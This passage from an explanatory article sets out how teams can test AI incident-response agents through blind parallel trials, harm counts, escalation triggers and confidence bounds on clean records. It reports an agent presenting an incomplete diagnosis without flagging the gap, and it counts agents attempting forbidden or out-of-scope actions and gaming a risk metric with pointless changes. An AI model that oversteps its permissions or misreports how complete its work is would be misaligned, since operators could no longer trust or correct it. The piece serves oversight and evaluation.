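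One engineer described an incident in which a job failed because the system couldn't download a program. ARGUS correctly reported the failed download but missed its cause, a clean-up policy in AWS that had deleted the program. ARGUS had no access to AWS, and its report didn't indicate that the diagnosis was incomplete. An agent with permission to act might have retried the job indefinitely. The six engineers, none of whom proposed full autonomy, wanted the agent to have read-only access by default, then a short list of permitted commands once it had built up a good record.

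An agent can also repair only part of a problem. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live test systems, where they had to repair the fault as well as explain it. Depending on the agent and model, 40.4 to 78.5% of the repairs succeeded. The agents did well on faults in applications and much worse on faults in lower layers, such as the operating system. When two faults occurred together, the agents tended to draw only partial conclusions. In one problem, one wrong setting stops a monitoring component from starting, while another breaks users' requests. If an agent repaired only the first, users' requests would still fail.

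Several methods can make escalation more reliable. Meta's agent returns a partial assessment that lists the gaps if it reaches its deadline, and its software prevents a failed query from counting as evidence that a symptom is absent. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from signals inside the model and did better than methods based on its output. They tested three small models on programming and database tasks. However, a team that rents a commercial model usually can't read such signals.

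A team could also give an agent more authority over the types of fault it has a better record of diagnosing, instead of relying on its confidence. Meta's agent named the exact cause in 55% of incidents involving infrastructure, hardware or networks, but only 25% of those involving experimental features. However, the type of fault is part of the diagnosis, so an agent that mistakes a lost cache for a shortage of servers would be judged on the wrong record.

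The most dependable trigger for calling a person is outside the agent. Monitoring software can call an engineer and withdraw the agent's permission to make changes if errors haven't fallen within five minutes of the first repair. This would stop Hochstein's cycle of failed repairs after one attempt, however confident the agent was. It wouldn't detect damage that the monitoring doesn't measure, such as missing records, so the team would still need to limit what the agent can do.

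### How a team can test its own agent

Tane suggests a trial in which a team takes its noisiest alert, gives an agent read-only access, and has it post its conclusion before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often an engineer reached a conclusion that the agent had not. This trial is easy to run, but it would make most agents look more accurate than they are. If 49 of 50 alerts are false alarms, a program that always answers "nothing is wrong" agrees with the engineers 98% of the time. Engineers who have already read the agent's answer are also more likely to agree with it.

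In a stricter trial, the agent and the engineer investigate the same incident in parallel. The agent can't change anything, and the engineer can't see its answer. The agent records its diagnosis, the exact repair it would have made, and whether it would have called a person. The team locks this answer before the engineer makes the first change, and keeps the agent out of the incident chat so it can't copy the engineer's conclusion. To keep some of the agent's help, the team could hide its answers in only a randomly chosen half of incidents. Comparing the two halves would also show whether the agent shortens outages.

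Once the postmortem is final, people score the agent's answer against it. The postmortem must not be based on the agent's own account, because the answer would then be checked against itself. At Meta, two experts independently scored a sample of investigations without knowing which configuration of the agent had produced them. Ghosh and colleagues leave out incidents without a reliable reference answer. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, but a team should include those incidents when it counts dangerous proposals. They may include the most confusing outages, and reviewers can often see that a proposed deletion was dangerous even if nobody found the cause.

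Routine user feedback is a poor substitute for this scoring. Birol Yildiz of iLert told SE Radio that his company can measure how quickly its agent finishes but not whether its diagnosis is right, because users rarely press the buttons for rating it.

The team should count harmful proposals separately from wrong diagnoses. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run a system over a long period, measures intervention risk as:

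risk = (actions outside the incident's scope + forbidden actions) / (actions carried out + forbidden actions)

If an agent carried out 38 actions, three of them outside the affected part of the system, and attempted two more that were forbidden, its risk would be 5/40, or 12.5%. An agent could lower this figure by making many pointless but harmless changes. For a trial, counting the incidents in which the agent proposed at least one harmful action is safer. This table gives invented results for 60 incidents.

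| What the agent would have done | Right repair | Wrong but harmless | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted alone | 36 | 6 | 3 | 45 |
| Called a person | 6 | 8 | 1 | 15 |

The agent's proposals were right in 42 of 60 incidents (70%), and in 36 of the 45 where it would have acted alone (80%), so it asked for help more often when it was wrong. But it would still have carried out three of its four harmful repairs without asking. That result matters most in deciding whether to let the agent act alone, and a team that looked only at the improvement from 70% to 80% would miss it.

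A fair test of escalation also needs incidents that nobody could solve from the available data. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which concerns failures of AI agents themselves, counts a case as unanswerable only if the visible data fits several causes. Hiding a few logs doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining data may still identify the cause.

The team then has to repeat the trial whenever the model or its instructions change. iLert records each query and result from real investigations and replays them with the new version. This is quick, but a new model may make a query that has no recorded result. Ghosh and colleagues add that a replay can't reproduce live permissions, query rate limits, or timing. The team can therefore use a replay to reject a bad update early, but should follow a good result with another parallel trial.

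### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the agent proposes no harmful action in any of n incidents. If its true rate of harmful proposals is h, and the incidents are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of h at which this chance falls to 5%:

h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Incidents without a harmful proposal | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
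|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 60 clean trials, a team still can't confidently rule out a harmful action in about one of every 20 incidents, because the upper bound on the rate is 4.9%. A single harmful proposal in those trials would raise the bound to about 7.7%. Even after 300 clean trials, the rate could be about 1%, which would mean about five harmful actions a year if the agent handled 500 incidents.

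Microsoft recommends two to four weeks of observation before autonomy, which is short by this standard. The busiest engineer in the ARGUS study handled about 30 incidents a month. At that pace, four weeks without an error would leave an upper bound on the error rate of nearly 10% for all incidents together, and 45% for a pattern that occurred five times. The true rates may be far lower. A few weeks may be enough for restarting one of many healthy copies of a program, because a mistake would do little harm, but they would provide almost no evidence that an agent can safely change a database.

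The figures are also too optimistic if the incidents are similar. Sixty alerts from the same recurring fault test the agent on only one problem. The Elasticsearch agent's 300 successful runs have this weakness, since at one run every five minutes they cover only 25 hours. The count also leaves out any runs that failed.

Rare, severe incidents remain almost untested. Suppose one incident in 200 is a complex outage of the type Hochstein fears. A trial of 300 incidents has a 22% chance of containing none at all. A team would need about 12,000 incidents to observe 60 of these outages, enough for a bound of about 5% on that type alone. Collecting them at 30 incidents a month would take 33 years, and the team would replace the model many times before then.

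Parallel trials also can't show whether an agent would stop after a failed repair or keep making things worse, because an agent that only proposes actions never sees their effects. A team has to test this in a separate live system. SREGym includes one suitable fault, in which a brief overload makes programs resend so many requests that the system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. Such drills can reveal that an agent is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that it is safe, because the worst outages often combine faults that nobody thought to inject.
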